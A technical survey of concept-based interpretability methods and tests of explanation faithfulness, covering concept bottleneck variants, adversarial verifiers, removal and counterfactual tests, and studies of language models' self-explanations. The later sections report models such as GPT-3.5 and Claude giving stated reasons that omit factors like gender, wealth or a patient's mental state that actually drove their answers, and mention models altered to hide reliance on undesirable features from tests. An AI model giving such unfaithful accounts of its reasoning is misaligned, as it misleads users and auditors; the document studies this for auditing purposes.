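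In CMR, the concept scores still come from a neural network that people can't read. *Interpretable Hierarchical Concept Reasoning through Attention-Guided Graph Learning* (Debot, Barbiero and colleagues, 2025) presents a later version that also uses rules to predict concepts from other concepts. For example, it can infer "danger in front" from "pedestrian present". The model gives each concept a priority, and the rules for a concept can use only higher-priority concepts, which prevents circular definitions. Correcting "pedestrian present" may then also change "danger in front" and everything that depends on it.

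These rules could make some ungrounded concepts easier to notice. Raman and colleagues found that a CBM could predict the colour of a hidden tail from the rest of the bird. If a hierarchical model did the same, its rule for tail colour might use only concepts about the head and body. The model also rounds concepts to yes or no before using them in other rules, so no information can leak through the decimal places of those scores.

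The concepts at the top of the hierarchy still come directly from a neural network. The selector also receives a vector with further information about the input, so its choice of rule can carry hidden information at every level. The rules describe how the model infers one concept from another, not what causes what in the world.

### Testing the selection with an adversary

The Neural Concept Verifier (Turan et al., ICML 2026) uses two neural networks instead of writing rules. The prover picks a few concepts, and the verifier makes the decision from their scores, with all other scores set to 0.

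Here too, the choice of concept could itself reveal the answer. The prover might always show the score for "striped chest" when the bird belongs to species A and the score for "white throat" when it belongs to species B. The verifier could then learn to identify the species from which concept it received and ignore the score. To discourage this, Turan and colleagues train a second, adversarial prover that picks concepts to mislead the verifier. It could show "striped chest" for birds of species B, so that a verifier relying on the choice of concept would misclassify them. The verifier is not told which prover made the selection, and it can abstain if it is unsure.

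Two measures describe the result:

- *Completeness* is the probability that the verifier gives the correct answer from the helpful prover's selection.
- *Soundness* is the probability that the verifier either gives the correct answer or abstains when it receives the adversarial prover's selection.

Neither is enough alone, since a verifier that always abstains has perfect soundness and zero completeness. In training, the verifier minimises

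(1 − γ) × loss on helpful selections + γ × loss on adversarial selections.

Turan and colleagues removed the adversary's influence on the verifier by setting γ to 0. Completeness stayed high, but soundness fell to 37.9% on CIFAR-100 and 10.4% on ImageNet. With the adversary's influence, soundness was close to 100% on most datasets.

| Dataset | Concepts selected | Completeness | Soundness |
|---|---|---|---|
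| CLEVR-Hans3 | 12 | 98.9% | 100% |
| CLEVR-Hans7 | 12 | 97.9% | 100% |
| CIFAR-100 | 32 | 83.3% | 99.99% |
| COCOLogic | 32 | 75.4% | 97.9% |
| ImageNet | 32 | 67.0% | 99.9% |

The Neural Concept Verifier was less accurate on ImageNet than a linear CBM, which reached 68.6%. It beat both linear and nonlinear CBMs on CIFAR-100 and COCOLogic, but it could select from all 10,000 of CLIP's concept scores, while the CBMs received only a sparse version of them. Given all the scores, the verifier reached 86.0% on CIFAR-100 and 77.1% on ImageNet without any provers, so the richer scores may explain the gains. On the CLEVR datasets, where both models used the same concepts, the Neural Concept Verifier was less than one percentage point more accurate than a nonlinear CBM.

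Restricting the verifier to 32 concepts therefore lowered accuracy by about 3 points on CIFAR-100 and 10 on ImageNet, and shorter explanations lowered it further. On ImageNet, accuracy was 56.0% with 4 concepts, 64.6% with 16 and 69.0% with 64, and the verifier needed more than 32 concepts to outperform the linear CBM.

Turan and colleagues also compared their model with DCR, which reached only 51.8% on CIFAR-100 and 38.6% on COCOLogic, and was too slow to train on ImageNet. But their version of DCR had to learn to recognise images from scratch, whereas the Neural Concept Verifier received CLIP's scores directly. The comparison shows that DCR is hard to scale to 10,000 concepts, but not how much accuracy a model loses by using rules.

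The game between the provers did not by itself stop the model from relying on misleading patterns. In the test with the grey cubes, its accuracy fell by 5.2 points on CLEVR-Hans3 and 6.2 on CLEVR-Hans7. Adding 105 training scenes without the patterns reduced these drops to 2.3 and 3.5 points, compared with 4.3 and 5.5 for a nonlinear CBM.

### What the selected concepts leave unexplained

A reader of the Neural Concept Verifier's explanation sees which 12 or 32 concepts reached the verifier, but not how the verifier combined them. The verifier is a neural network, and 32 concepts have far too many combinations to check one by one. The list narrows down what the decision can depend on, but the reader can't use it to work out how changing one of the concepts would affect the decision.

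Turan and colleagues connect their measures to a mathematical guarantee about how informative the selected concepts are. The guarantee concerns precision. For each class, this is the probability that two images agree on whether they belong to it, given that they have the same values for the concepts selected from one of them. If ε_c is the completeness error and ε_s the soundness error for that class, precision is at least

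1 − ε_c − *q*ε_s / (1 − ε_c + *q*ε_s/*B*), where *q* = κ/α.

*B* measures how unequal the class sizes are. κ measures how far features can be concentrated in a few images of one class but spread across many images of another, and α compares the adversarial prover's strength with the helpful prover's. With equal class sizes (*B* = 1) and error rates of ε_c = 0.05 and ε_s = 0.001, precision is at least 0.95 if κ and α are both 1, but the guaranteed minimum falls to 0.70 if κ is 32 and α is 0.1.

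Turan and colleagues do not estimate κ and α, which in general cannot be estimated from data. They treat the theory as motivation for their method, not as a certificate for any of their models. Precision is also impractical to measure with CLIP's continuous scores, because two images almost never have exactly the same scores for 32 concepts. The reported soundness applies only to the adversary they trained, and a stronger one might mislead the verifier more often.

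They also call an explanation faithful if completeness and soundness are high and the assumptions behind the guarantee hold. This definition requires the selected concepts to reliably indicate the correct class, but not that anyone can work out how the verifier used them.

The evidence that the explanations make sense to people consists of examples. For six ImageNet classes, Turan and colleagues list the five concepts that the prover selected most often across 32 images. For "cowboy hat", these were "fedora", "cowgirl", "rodeo", "southwestern" and "boots". For "candle", they included "advent" but also "yen" and "cover". Turan and colleagues chose these classes because the concepts were clearly meaningful, and they say the quality varies across the others. The lists show only 5 of the 32 concepts that the verifier received for each image.

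### Whether the trade-off can be avoided

All of these designs accept some hidden computation in exchange for accuracy. Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026), in *The Standard Interpretable Model*, argue that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is "an artefact of model design". Their theory starts from three premises about an interpretable model:

1. The model and the user agree on what each concept means. If a change to the input makes a concept apply more strongly according to the user, the model's score for it must also rise.
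2. The output depends only on the concepts. A change to the input that leaves every concept score the same must leave the output the same.
3. The model combines concepts only in ways that the user can work through.

The first premise is simple to test because it concerns the order of the scores, not their exact values. Barbiero and colleagues made increasingly red copies of a handwritten digit and asked two vision-language models, Moondream2 and Qwen2, which of two copies was redder. The answer sometimes changed when the two pictures were swapped. But matching each picture to the nearest of a series of ordered examples ranked the copies perfectly, so Moondream2's internal representation did contain the right order.

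As formalised, however, the premises do not rule out leakage. The earlier model that used the second decimal place of its stripe score to separate two striped species can satisfy all three premises while telling the species apart by their beaks. Its scores can still be higher for all striped birds than for all plain ones, its output depends only on the score, and its predictor is linear. Barbiero and colleagues try to prevent leakage in their language models by training the predictor on true concept labels, but the premises do not require this.

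The premises can also cost accuracy when the concept list is incomplete or the permitted predictor is too simple. To recover what is lost, Barbiero and colleagues add a residual, a neural network that sees the whole input:

total = concept part + residual.

They place two conditions on the residual. *Isolation* means that the residual cannot affect how the concept part learns. The concept part learns from its own errors, and the residual learns to correct the remaining errors, so switching off the residual leaves the same model as training the concept part alone. *Consistency* means that changing a concept shifts the total by the same amount as it shifts the concept part.

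In the first striped-chest example, the concept part gave species A a total of 1.1, or a probability of 0.75. If the residual adds −1.5, the total falls to −0.4 and the probability to 0.40, so the model rejects species A. Consistency guarantees that removing the stripes would lower the total by 1.8 with or without the residual. The reader therefore knows how much the stripes contributed, but not why the model rejected the species, because the reason is in the residual.

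The trade-off therefore remains within the model, because the full model is more accurate than its readable concept part but its output no longer depends only on the concepts. *Quantifying the Accuracy-Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, by contrast, describes "inherent trade-offs" across designs that pass extra information around the concepts, and proposes a training penalty that makes a model rely less on that information. Giuseppe Marra is an author of both papers. Their views are compatible if the claim about an artefact means only that an accurate model can contain a readable part.

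### The evidence from language models

Barbiero and colleagues tested their theory on small language models with about 4 to 10 million parameters. The models learned to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a corpus based on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories. The concept-based models used 623 automatically extracted concepts, which a linear step mapped to a vocabulary of 2,000 tokens.

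The researchers measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better. A model that used only concepts had more than ten times the perplexity of an ordinary language model. Adding the isolated residual closed most of this gap and gave the best result among the concept-based models. Perplexity was still higher than the ordinary model's, even though the model with the residual had more parameters (6.0 million versus 4.2 million). The researchers nevertheless write in the abstract that such models match ordinary ones. With the residual switched off, perplexity returned to about the level of the concepts-only model, so most of the improvement came from the residual, which people cannot interpret.

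The concepts remained useful for control despite the residual. Changing a concept affected the next token only about a third as much in a model with an unrestricted residual as in the concepts-only model. With the isolated residual, the effect was about twice as large as with the unrestricted one, and it was the same whether the residual was on or off. Switching on a group of related concepts more than doubled the probability of the associated tokens.

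Barbiero and colleagues also examined Steerling-8B, a much larger language model built around concepts. They measured how far small changes that affect the model's output also affect its concepts. A score of 0 means the concepts account for all such changes, and 1 means they account for none. With about 500 of the model's 33,000 labelled concepts, the score was below 0.1, compared with above 0.8 for the written reasoning that another model, Qwen2.5, produced alongside its answers.

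The Steerling result is weaker than it looks. The analysis left out about 101,000 concepts without human labels, so it may not describe the full model. Adding more concepts also tends to lower the score whatever they mean, because together they cover more of the possible changes. A comparison with 500 meaningless concepts would show how much of the result depends on what the concepts mean. When Barbiero and colleagues kept only the 16 most active concepts, the output depended on those 16 alone, but the model's predictions got worse.

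### What the theory assumes about the reader

The Standard Interpretable Model describes an idealised user with a fixed vocabulary, a way to score each concept and limited capacity for computation. Barbiero and colleagues say that nobody could meaningfully process a rule with a thousand conditions, and that even 500 concepts are hard to inspect. Yet they count their small language models as meeting the limit on computation because the step from concepts to tokens is linear, even though with 623 concepts and 2,000 tokens it has about 1.2 million weights.

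The theory could include a limit on the number of concepts, but someone would have to know what limit suits a particular reader. Barbiero and colleagues argue that once the premises are fixed, checking whether a model satisfies them takes mathematics or measurement, not a user study. This is reasonable for the first two premises if the user's concept scores are known. For the third, however, proving that a predictor is linear does not show that a radiologist can use it. Barbiero and colleagues accept that user studies can test whether people correctly predict a model's behaviour, but their experiments include no such study.

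### Choosing a design

The choice of design depends on what the reader needs to do with the explanation and on how much accuracy a simpler model would lose. A linear CBM is a good starting point, because the other designs add hidden computation that only a clear gain in accuracy can justify.

| Design | Suitable when | What the reader sees | What to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CBM | It is about as accurate as the alternatives | Every concept's weight | Leakage and near-duplicate concepts |
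| Deep Concept Reasoner | People need to understand individual decisions | A short rule for one input | Whether inputs with the same scores receive different rules |
| Concept-based memory reasoning | Experts must approve the rules in advance | The whole rulebook and the selected rule | How often a rejected input satisfies another rule |
| Hierarchical memory reasoning | Concepts depend on one another and people will correct them | Rules for concepts as well as decisions | Whether the concepts at the top are grounded |
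| Neural Concept Verifier | The concept list is long and short rules are not accurate enough | The few concepts that reach the verifier | Accuracy with fewer concepts, and soundness against a stronger adversary |
| Concept part with an isolated residual | The task needs information that the concepts lack | Each concept's contribution and the size of the residual | How often the residual reverses the decision |

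## Testing explanations of a model that was not built around concepts

Every design in the previous section requires a developer to build the model around concepts. Most image classifiers and language models in use have no concept layer, so explaining their decisions in terms of concepts requires looking for the concepts in the model's activations or input. The result is usually a list of concepts, each with a score for how much it mattered. Nothing forces the decision to depend on those concepts, so the auditor has to test whether it does.

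### Finding concepts in a trained model

TCAV, the method that lets an analyst define a concept through examples, represents the concept as a direction among the model's activations. The analyst collects pictures of striped things and pictures of other things, runs both sets through the model, and trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. The concept activation vector *v* points straight across the boundary towards the striped side. The analyst then calculates how the total for a class would change if an image's activations *a* moved slightly in that direction:

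sensitivity = ∇*f*(*a*) · *v*,

where *f* is the part of the model that turns the activations into the total, and ∇*f* is its gradient. If the gradient is (2, −1) and *v* is (0.6, 0.8), the sensitivity is 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4, so a step of 0.1 towards "striped" raises the total by about 0.04.

The TCAV score is the share of a class's images for which the sensitivity is positive. It ignores the size of the effect, so a concept that raises the total only slightly can still score 1 if it does so for every image. A concept with a large effect can score lower if the effect changes direction. Under the "exactly one of the two" rule, for example, stripes would score 0.5 if males and females were equally common. Meaningless directions can also score highly, so analysts compare the result with scores for vectors learned from random pictures. Mollapour, Dehghani and colleagues (2026) note in *ConceptSMILE*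 that the result can also depend on the choice of example pictures and layer.

TCAV only tests concepts that the analyst has thought of. Matrix factorisation looks for them automatically. It takes a matrix *A*, in which each row holds the activations for one image patch, and approximates it as

*A* ≈ *UV*.

Each row of *V* is a direction, and each number in *U* measures how strongly one direction is present in one patch. If neither matrix may contain negative numbers, a patch can only be a sum of parts, such as 0.8 of one direction plus 0.3 of another. The well-known methods ICE and CRAFT work this way. CRAFT also repeats the factorisation at other layers of the network to split concepts into sub-concepts. Both methods need non-negative activations, so they don't work on many vision transformers.

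A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns a much longer list of directions but uses only a few of them at a time. It computes scores *u* = ReLU(*Wa* + *b*) from the activations *a*, then rebuilds the activations as *a* ≈ *uV*. During training, a penalty or a fixed limit keeps most of the scores at zero. The list can contain 16,384 directions, of which perhaps 16 are active at any one place in an image. Researchers use sparse autoencoders on both language models and image models.

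A direction that an algorithm finds has no name. A person or another model has to look at the inputs that activate it most strongly and decide what they have in common. The name can be wrong even when the direction matters to the decision, so all the checks on grounding also apply here.

### Rebuilding the output from the concepts

One test of faithfulness is to try to recover the model's output from the explanation alone. This requires a surrogate, a simpler function that stands in for the model and turns the concept scores into an output. The closer the surrogate's output is to the model's, the more faithful the explanation. *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (Kumar and Ahuja, 2025) shows that the choice of surrogate can determine the result.

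They examined the surrogates that accompany two existing methods, ConceptSHAP and ICE. ConceptSHAP searches for directions sufficient to preserve accuracy. Its surrogate trains a neural network with about a million parameters to turn the concept scores back into activations, then runs the rest of the original model on them. The ICE surrogate also rebuilds the activations and runs the original model, but trains nothing new. In both cases, most of the computation from concepts to decision happens inside the original network, which is what needed explaining, and a person reading the explanation cannot do that computation. Neither surrogate uses the importance numbers that the explanation displays.

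Kumar and Ahuja propose a surrogate that only multiplies and adds. For class *i*, it computes

*ŷ_i* = Σ_k α_{i,k} *s*_{i,k},

where *s*_{i,k} is the score of concept *k* and α_{i,k} is its displayed importance for that class. They compare the result with the model's output across all classes, not just the winning one. One of their measures is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of class probabilities, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they do not overlap at all.

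To test the surrogates themselves, they used an image classifier with 101 classes and three explanations whose relative quality they knew in advance. The first used the weights of the model's own last layer, which reproduce its output exactly. The second kept the same concepts but randomised their importances, and the third randomised both the concepts and their importances.

| Explanation | ConceptSHAP's surrogate: same top class | ICE's surrogate: same top class | Linear surrogate: same top class | Linear surrogate: probability error |
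|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own last layer | 9.0% | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Random importances | 9.0% | 100% | 97.5% | 0.86 |
| Random concepts and importances | 97.6% | 3.3% | 1.3% | 0.88 |

ConceptSHAP's surrogate gave its best result to the explanation made of random numbers. The likely reason, which also underlies Schmalwasser and colleagues' proof about random concepts, is that enough random scores preserve the information in the activations, and a trained network can learn to extract it. With a different training loss, the surrogate matched the top class about 6% of the time in all three cases, so its results did not distinguish them. ICE's surrogate detected the random concepts but gave random importances a perfect result. The linear surrogate detected both, but only through the probability error, since an explanation with random importances still matched the top class almost perfectly.

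Kumar and Ahuja then used the linear surrogate to compare seven methods on the same classifier, with five concepts (or groups of directions) per class.

| Method | How it finds concepts | Same top class | Probability error |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDISCO | Singular value decomposition | 0.2% | 0.93 |
| ConceptSHAP | Directions trained to preserve accuracy | 6.3% | 0.88 |
| CRAFT | Repeated matrix factorisation | 90.6% | 0.88 |
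| ICE | Matrix factorisation | 98.9% | 0.63 |
| MCD | Groups of directions | 99.4% | 0.43 |
| HU-MCD | Groups of directions from segmented images | 99.7% | 0.38 |
| Sparse autoencoder | A long list with few active directions | 99.2% | 0.20 |

They conclude that none of the methods is faithful. On a second task, estimating a person's age from a photograph, the sum differed from the model's own estimate by an average of 3.67 years for the sparse autoencoder and 32.6 years for CDISCO. With more concepts, four of the methods hardly improved or got worse, and only MCD and HU-MCD improved steadily before levelling off.

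The verdict assumes that the importances are weights in a sum, which is not how every method defines them. CRAFT's importances come from a sensitivity analysis, which estimates how strongly the output varies with each concept. They could rank the concepts correctly and still be on the wrong scale for adding up. The benchmark shows that a reader who multiplies and adds the displayed numbers will not get the model's output. This defect is serious if an explanation suggests that its importances can be used this way, but less so if it only ranks the concepts.

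A surrogate can also reproduce the model's output without error and teach the reader nothing. The "perfect" explanation in the first table has one concept for each class, which is the direction the last layer uses to recognise that class. This amounts to saying that the model chose "candle" because the candle score was high. Kumar and Ahuja accept that their measure does not test whether people can understand the concepts, and they recommend reporting it alongside a test that does. The measure also covers only the last layer, where the real model is linear too. At an earlier layer, a linear surrogate may fail because the rest of the network is not linear, even if the concepts are the right ones.

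Finally, a surrogate's good fit is evidence only about the step it imitates. In an audit of eye scans, Mollapour and colleagues report an R² of 0.85 for a surrogate, meaning that it accounts for 85% of the variation in what it predicts. This surrogate predicts how the concept scores change when someone alters parts of the image, so its R² could be high even if the diagnosis did not depend on the concepts at all.

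### Removing or keeping the top concepts

Removal tests need no surrogate. The auditor deletes concepts one at a time, starting with the highest-ranked in the explanation, and watches the model's output. If the ranking is right, the model's score for the predicted class should fall quickly at first. The reverse test keeps only the top concepts and checks whether the decision stays the same. Researchers have deleted concepts in many ways, including painting image regions grey, filling them in with plausible background, setting the model's weights to zero and setting the concept scores to zero.

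Kumar and Ahuja reject such tests, partly because nobody knows how to delete a concept cleanly. A score of 0 may not mean that the concept is absent. For example, if every photograph of a bird scores between 4 and 6 for "feathers", a score of 0 doesn't match any of them. Deleting one concept may also disturb others that share some of its activations.

Their other reason, which also applies to blacking out part of an image, is that the altered activations may be unlike any that occurred in training. A steep fall in the total can then mean that the deletion broke the model, not that the decision depended on the concept. This also makes it possible to deceive the test. Researchers have altered models so that they rely on an undesirable feature for real inputs but show no sign of it on such unnatural ones.

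The second objection is weaker at the last layer of activations than at earlier ones. Usually only one linear step separates that layer from the totals, and it processes unusual values the same way as any others, so deleting a concept there removes exactly its share of the total. When many nonlinear layers follow the deletion, the damage is unpredictable. An auditor can limit it by replacing the concept's score with its score from another real image, preferably one that is similar in other respects, instead of with zero. Removing the same number of randomly chosen concepts gives a baseline for how much of the fall is due to the damage alone.

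Even a clean deletion can mislead when concepts can substitute for each other, like the fever and the rash in the earlier example. Suppose a model gives species A 3 points if it detects the species' head pattern, its striped chest, or both, and 1 more point if it detects reeds in the background.

| Concepts left in place | Total for species A |
|---|---|
| All three | 4 |
| Striped chest and reeds | 4 |
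| Head pattern and reeds | 4 |
| Head pattern and striped chest | 3 |
| Reeds only | 1 |
| Head pattern only | 3 |
| Striped chest only | 3 |

Removing one concept at a time makes only the reeds seem to matter, because the head pattern and the chest can each make up for the loss of the other. Keeping one concept at a time reverses the ranking, with the head pattern and the chest at 3 points each and the reeds at 1. Both tests are valid, but removal identifies the concepts the decision needs, while keeping one at a time identifies those that are enough to produce most of it. An auditor who gets different rankings from the two tests has probably found concepts that substitute for each other, and can confirm this by removing them together.

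This matters most with long lists of discovered concepts, which often contain several versions of the same concept. It also means an explanation can pass a removal test because it happens to list all the substitutes near the top, while an equally accurate one that lists only one of them fails.

### When the contributions add up exactly

Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *FaCT*, avoid both the surrogate and the estimated importances. They start with an image classifier made of B-cos layers, a type of layer whose output is always a weighted sum of its input, with weights that depend on that input. They then insert a sparse autoencoder into the trained network and pass only the rebuilt activations on to the remaining layers. Because a chain of weighted sums is itself a weighted sum, the total for a class is

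total = Σ_k *w_k*(*u*) *u_k*,

where *u* contains the concept scores at every position in the image. Each term is the contribution of one concept, and the terms add up to the model's total exactly. The same calculation traces a concept back to the pixels that activated it, or to concepts in an earlier layer. In one example, an early "curve" concept supplied 2.9% of the activation of a later "wheel" concept.

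Accuracy on ImageNet fell by less than 3%. The decomposition can also help explain mistakes. When the model mistook a photograph of basketball for volleyball, concepts such as "ball", "jersey" and "limbs" contributed to the totals for both sports, which explains the confusion more specifically than a heatmap would.

An exact sum does not tell the reader what would happen if a concept changed, because the weights change with the concepts. Suppose a model gives species A 2 points if a bird has both a striped chest and a white throat, and none otherwise. Its total is 2*c₁c₂*, which can be written as a weighted sum in more than one way:

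2*c₁c₂* = (*c₂*)*c₁* + (*c₁*)*c₂* = (2*c₂*)*c₁* + (0)*c₂*.

For a bird with both features, the first version assigns 1 point to each, and the second assigns 2 points to the stripes and none to the throat. Both sums are exact, but removing either feature would lower the score by 2 points, and neither version shows this for both features. FaCT takes its weights from the way the network computes the total. This is a principled way to choose among such sums, but the fact that the weights add up to the total is not evidence for that choice.

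FaCT's guarantee applies to the altered network, so if a hospital uses the original classifier, FaCT explains a similar network instead. Retraining the autoencoder with a different limit on active concepts produced a noticeably different list of concepts, with a similarity of 0.70 to 0.76 out of 1, and the contributions would add up exactly for each list.

In a removal test, ranking concepts by their FaCT contributions identified the influential ones better than two older importance measures did. But in an early layer, deleting a few concepts made accuracy collapse. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues traced this to a few concepts that were active in every image. They suspect that these concepts represent average activations that the autoencoder always needs. Such a concept can make a large contribution without giving the reader any information about the particular image. When the researchers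 protected these concepts from deletion, the collapse disappeared, and FaCT's ranking was still the best of those tested.

The FaCT paper states that faithful contributions do not guarantee understandable concepts. In a study with 38 participants, people rated FaCT's concepts as much easier to interpret than the network's ordinary channels, but some concepts still received low ratings. Naming the concepts is a separate step that can introduce errors. An automatic naming tool labeled the ball concept "balls" and the jersey concept "jerseys", but its best suggestion for the limb concept was "flexible".

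### Changing the concept in the input

Editing the input avoids unnatural activations, provided the edited input is natural. The auditor changes one concept, such as the quality of the food in a restaurant review, and compares the change in the model's output with the effect the explanation attributes to that concept. Such edits are easier to make in text than in photographs, because a writer can change a single fact and still produce an ordinary sentence.

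Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022), in *CEBaB*, turned this into a benchmark. They paid crowd workers to rewrite 2,299 restaurant reviews, each time changing what the review said about one of food, service, ambiance or noise. For example, a review that praised the lobster but complained about the waiter might be rewritten to complain about both. Five other workers checked each of the resulting 15,089 texts, and in 99% of cases the majority agreed that the edit had made the intended change.

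For each pair of texts, the true effect of the concept is the difference between the model's two outputs. An explanation's error is the distance between that effect and the one it predicts. Explanations are therefore judged against the model's behaviour, not the facts about restaurants. When the service changed from bad to good, human ratings rose by 0.98 stars on average, but a fine-tuned language model's ratings rose by 1.42, so a faithful explanation of the model would predict the larger increase.

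Most of the tested methods, including TCAV and ConceptSHAP, did worse than a simple baseline. The baseline searched for another real review with the desired combination of food, service, ambiance and noise, and used the difference in the model's output as its estimate. The comparison was somewhat unequal because the baseline received both the specific change to estimate and predicted labels for all four concepts, while TCAV and ConceptSHAP received neither. Even so, an auditor could learn less from a method with access to the model's internal workings than from the model's output on a second review.

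Human rewriting is expensive, and restaurant reviews are short and simple. In *LIBERTy*, Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) generate the texts instead. They define a causal model, a set of equations that determine how concepts influence one another, and have GPT-4o write a text from the resulting values. To change a concept, they set it to a new value, recalculate everything that depends on it, and have GPT-4o write the text again with the same template and fictional author. Their three datasets cover job applications, descriptions of symptoms and interviews with nurses about violence at work, and the texts average more than 300 words.

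Toker and colleagues tested eight explanation methods on five models. One of their measures is how often an explanation correctly ranks two changes by their effect. The best method, which looks for a similar text using a network fine-tuned for the same task, was right 74% of the time. The method that asks a language model to write the edited text was right only 49% of the time, about as often as guessing, although it had been the best on CEBaB. They suggest that language models are good at imitating how human editors rewrite a review, which scores well on CEBaB.

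The two benchmarks also measure different effects. CEBaB's editors changed one aspect and left the others alone, whereas changing one concept in *LIBERTy* can change others. A candidate's gender affects education and work experience in the causal model, so changing the gender can change the rest of the application as well. A screening model that ignores gender but uses experience would then show an effect of gender. This measure suits a study of how a model treats groups of applicants, but not a test of whether the model responds to the word "woman" itself. In the job applications, race was among the three most influential concepts for GPT-4o, but neither of the two methods that Toker and colleagues list for this case included it in its top three. Part of race's influence may have come through other concepts.

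### Testing the reasons that language models give

A language model can write an explanation of its decision, usually in terms of concepts such as an applicant's experience or a patient's symptoms. *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) starts with an example in which GPT-3.5 chose between a man and a woman for a nursing job. Over 100 trials, it chose the woman 74% of the time, and its explanations cited age, skills and character but never gender. When the researchers swapped the candidates' genders and changed nothing else, it chose the other candidate, now a woman, 70% of the time, and its explanations still never mentioned gender.

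Their method extends this comparison to every concept in a question. A second language model lists the concepts and writes versions of the question in which one of them is different or missing. The researchers then calculate two numbers for each concept:

- The *causal effect* is how far the edit shifts the distribution of the model's answers.
- The *explanation-implied effect* is the share of the model's explanations that present the concept as a reason.

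Faithfulness is the correlation between the concepts' effects and how often the model mentions them, calculated across the concepts in a question. It is 1 if the model mentions concepts in proportion to their effects, around 0 if there is no relation, and negative if the model tends to mention the concepts that matter less. Because a question may contain only three or four concepts, a statistical model pools information from similar questions.

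One question described a rich man and a low-income man helping with a bake sale. The low-income man asked for help with measurements, and the rich man checked the oven. The question was who is generally incompetent, and "undetermined" was one of the possible answers.

| | GPT-3.5: effect | GPT-3.5: mentioned | GPT-4o: effect | GPT-4o: mentioned | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: effect | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: mentioned |
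|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the men were doing | 0.37 | 100% | 0.03 | 100% | 0.03 | 55% |
| What they had signed up for | 0.04 | 2% | 0.03 | 0% | 0.03 | 0% |
| How wealthy they were | 0.28 | 2% | 0.64 | 0% | 0.03 | 10% |
| Faithfulness | 0.72 | | −0.34 | | 0.45 | |

All three models nearly always answered "undetermined", and the explanations from the two GPT models cited the ambiguity of the question. But when the researchers removed the information about wealth, both GPT models often chose the man who asked for help, although the question was just as ambiguous. The mention of wealth had apparently triggered safety training that discourages stereotypes, but the explanations did not mention this effect.

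The individual pairs of numbers in the table are more useful to an auditor than the correlation score. GPT-3.5 has the best score even though wealth had a large effect on its answers and almost never appeared in its explanations. Claude's three effects are equal to two decimal places, so they contain almost no information for a correlation, and its score of 0.45 probably comes more from the pooling than from this question.

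On 30 questions about social bias, faithfulness was 0.75 for GPT-3.5, 0.62 for Claude and 0.56 for GPT-4o. On 30 medical exam questions, it was 0.50, 0.30 and 0.34, respectively. The intervals around these figures are so wide (0.42 to 1.00 for the highest) that the ranking of the models is uncertain. In one medical case, a young woman with signs of an eating disorder had collapsed at cheerleading practice. Her mental state on arrival had the largest effect on Claude's answer, but none of Claude's explanations mentioned it. Nearly all of them mentioned her vital signs, which had much less effect.

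Newer models still have this problem. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, which takes a favourable view of such explanations overall, describes a traffic dilemma in which GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men instead of swerving into four women. It explained that it would not take active measures, but it swerved when the genders were swapped. On clinical questions, *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) found that only 19.2% of the symptoms and 31.8% of the anatomical findings that models cited drove the answer. These figures may be low partly because a patient usually has several findings that point to the same diagnosis, so removing any one of them may not change the answer.

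*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* also criticises changing one concept at a time, because this misses interactions, and reports that Matton and colleagues' procedure produced medically inconsistent patients when applied to breast cancer records. It instead compares real records that differ in up to two features, but when two differ, the auditor cannot tell which one changed the answer. Whatever edits the auditor chooses, *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that asking a model to explain itself can alter its decision. The auditor therefore has to request explanations in the test if users will request them in practice, and omit them otherwise.

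### Making the stated reasons more faithful

If a test checks only whether an explanation mentions the influential concepts, a model can pass by mentioning everything in the question. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) therefore sorts each edit by whether it changed the decision and whether the explanation mentioned it. During training, it rewards the model for mentioning what changed the decision and leaving out what did not.

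*A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (Luo, Nahian and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that changes a model's decision to fit its explanation. The model first gives an answer and an explanation. A second model then deletes from the question every concept not cited as an influence in the explanation, and the first model answers the edited question in a fresh conversation. The deleted concepts therefore cannot be hidden influences on the new answer.

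They tested it on factual questions with an added hint, such as a remark that the user likes one of the options, and selected questions where the hint had changed the model's answer. The correlation between effects and mentions rose from 0.27 to 0.87 for Qwen3.5-9B and from 0.34 to 0.92 for Gemma-4-12B. Simply telling the models to ignore the user's opinion raised it to 0.48 and 0.57.

The improvement does not show that the models disclosed more of what influenced their answers. Each question had only two concepts, the question itself and the hint. Deleting an unmentioned hint leaves it with no effect on the answer and no mentions in the explanation, while the question has both. The points therefore form two clusters, which produce a high correlation between effects and mentions. The procedure also depends on the second model deleting every trace of a concept and on the new explanation citing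 the same concepts as the old one.

Luo and colleagues argue that hidden influences are often ones that should not affect the decision, such as gender in hiring. That is true of hints but much less true of medicine. In the case of the young woman who collapsed, Claude's explanations left out her mental state, so the procedure would have deleted that information. The second answer would have a more faithful explanation but use less of the relevant evidence.

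### Looking inside a language model

Sparse autoencoders can be used to check a model's stated reasons against what happens inside it. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) compared the features active when a language model answered directly with those active when it wrote out its reasoning first, using the same autoencoder for both so that the features were comparable. The two sets of features overlapped substantially across five models and four sets of reasoning problems.

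The amount of overlap was a poor guide to whether the shared features mattered. The study removed these features to measure how much the model's answer depended on them, and the effect could be strong or weak at similar levels of overlap. Some shared features that affected the answer had no counterpart in the written reasoning. As in other removal tests, a weak effect may also mean that other features made up for the missing ones.

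*LLM Explainability with Counterfactual Chains and Causal Graphs* (2026) draws a graph of how concepts in a text lead to the model's classification, without using the model's activations. The model being explained proposes the concepts and generates the edited texts used to build the graph. This makes the method fully automatic, but the graph will omit any concept that the model uses without proposing it.

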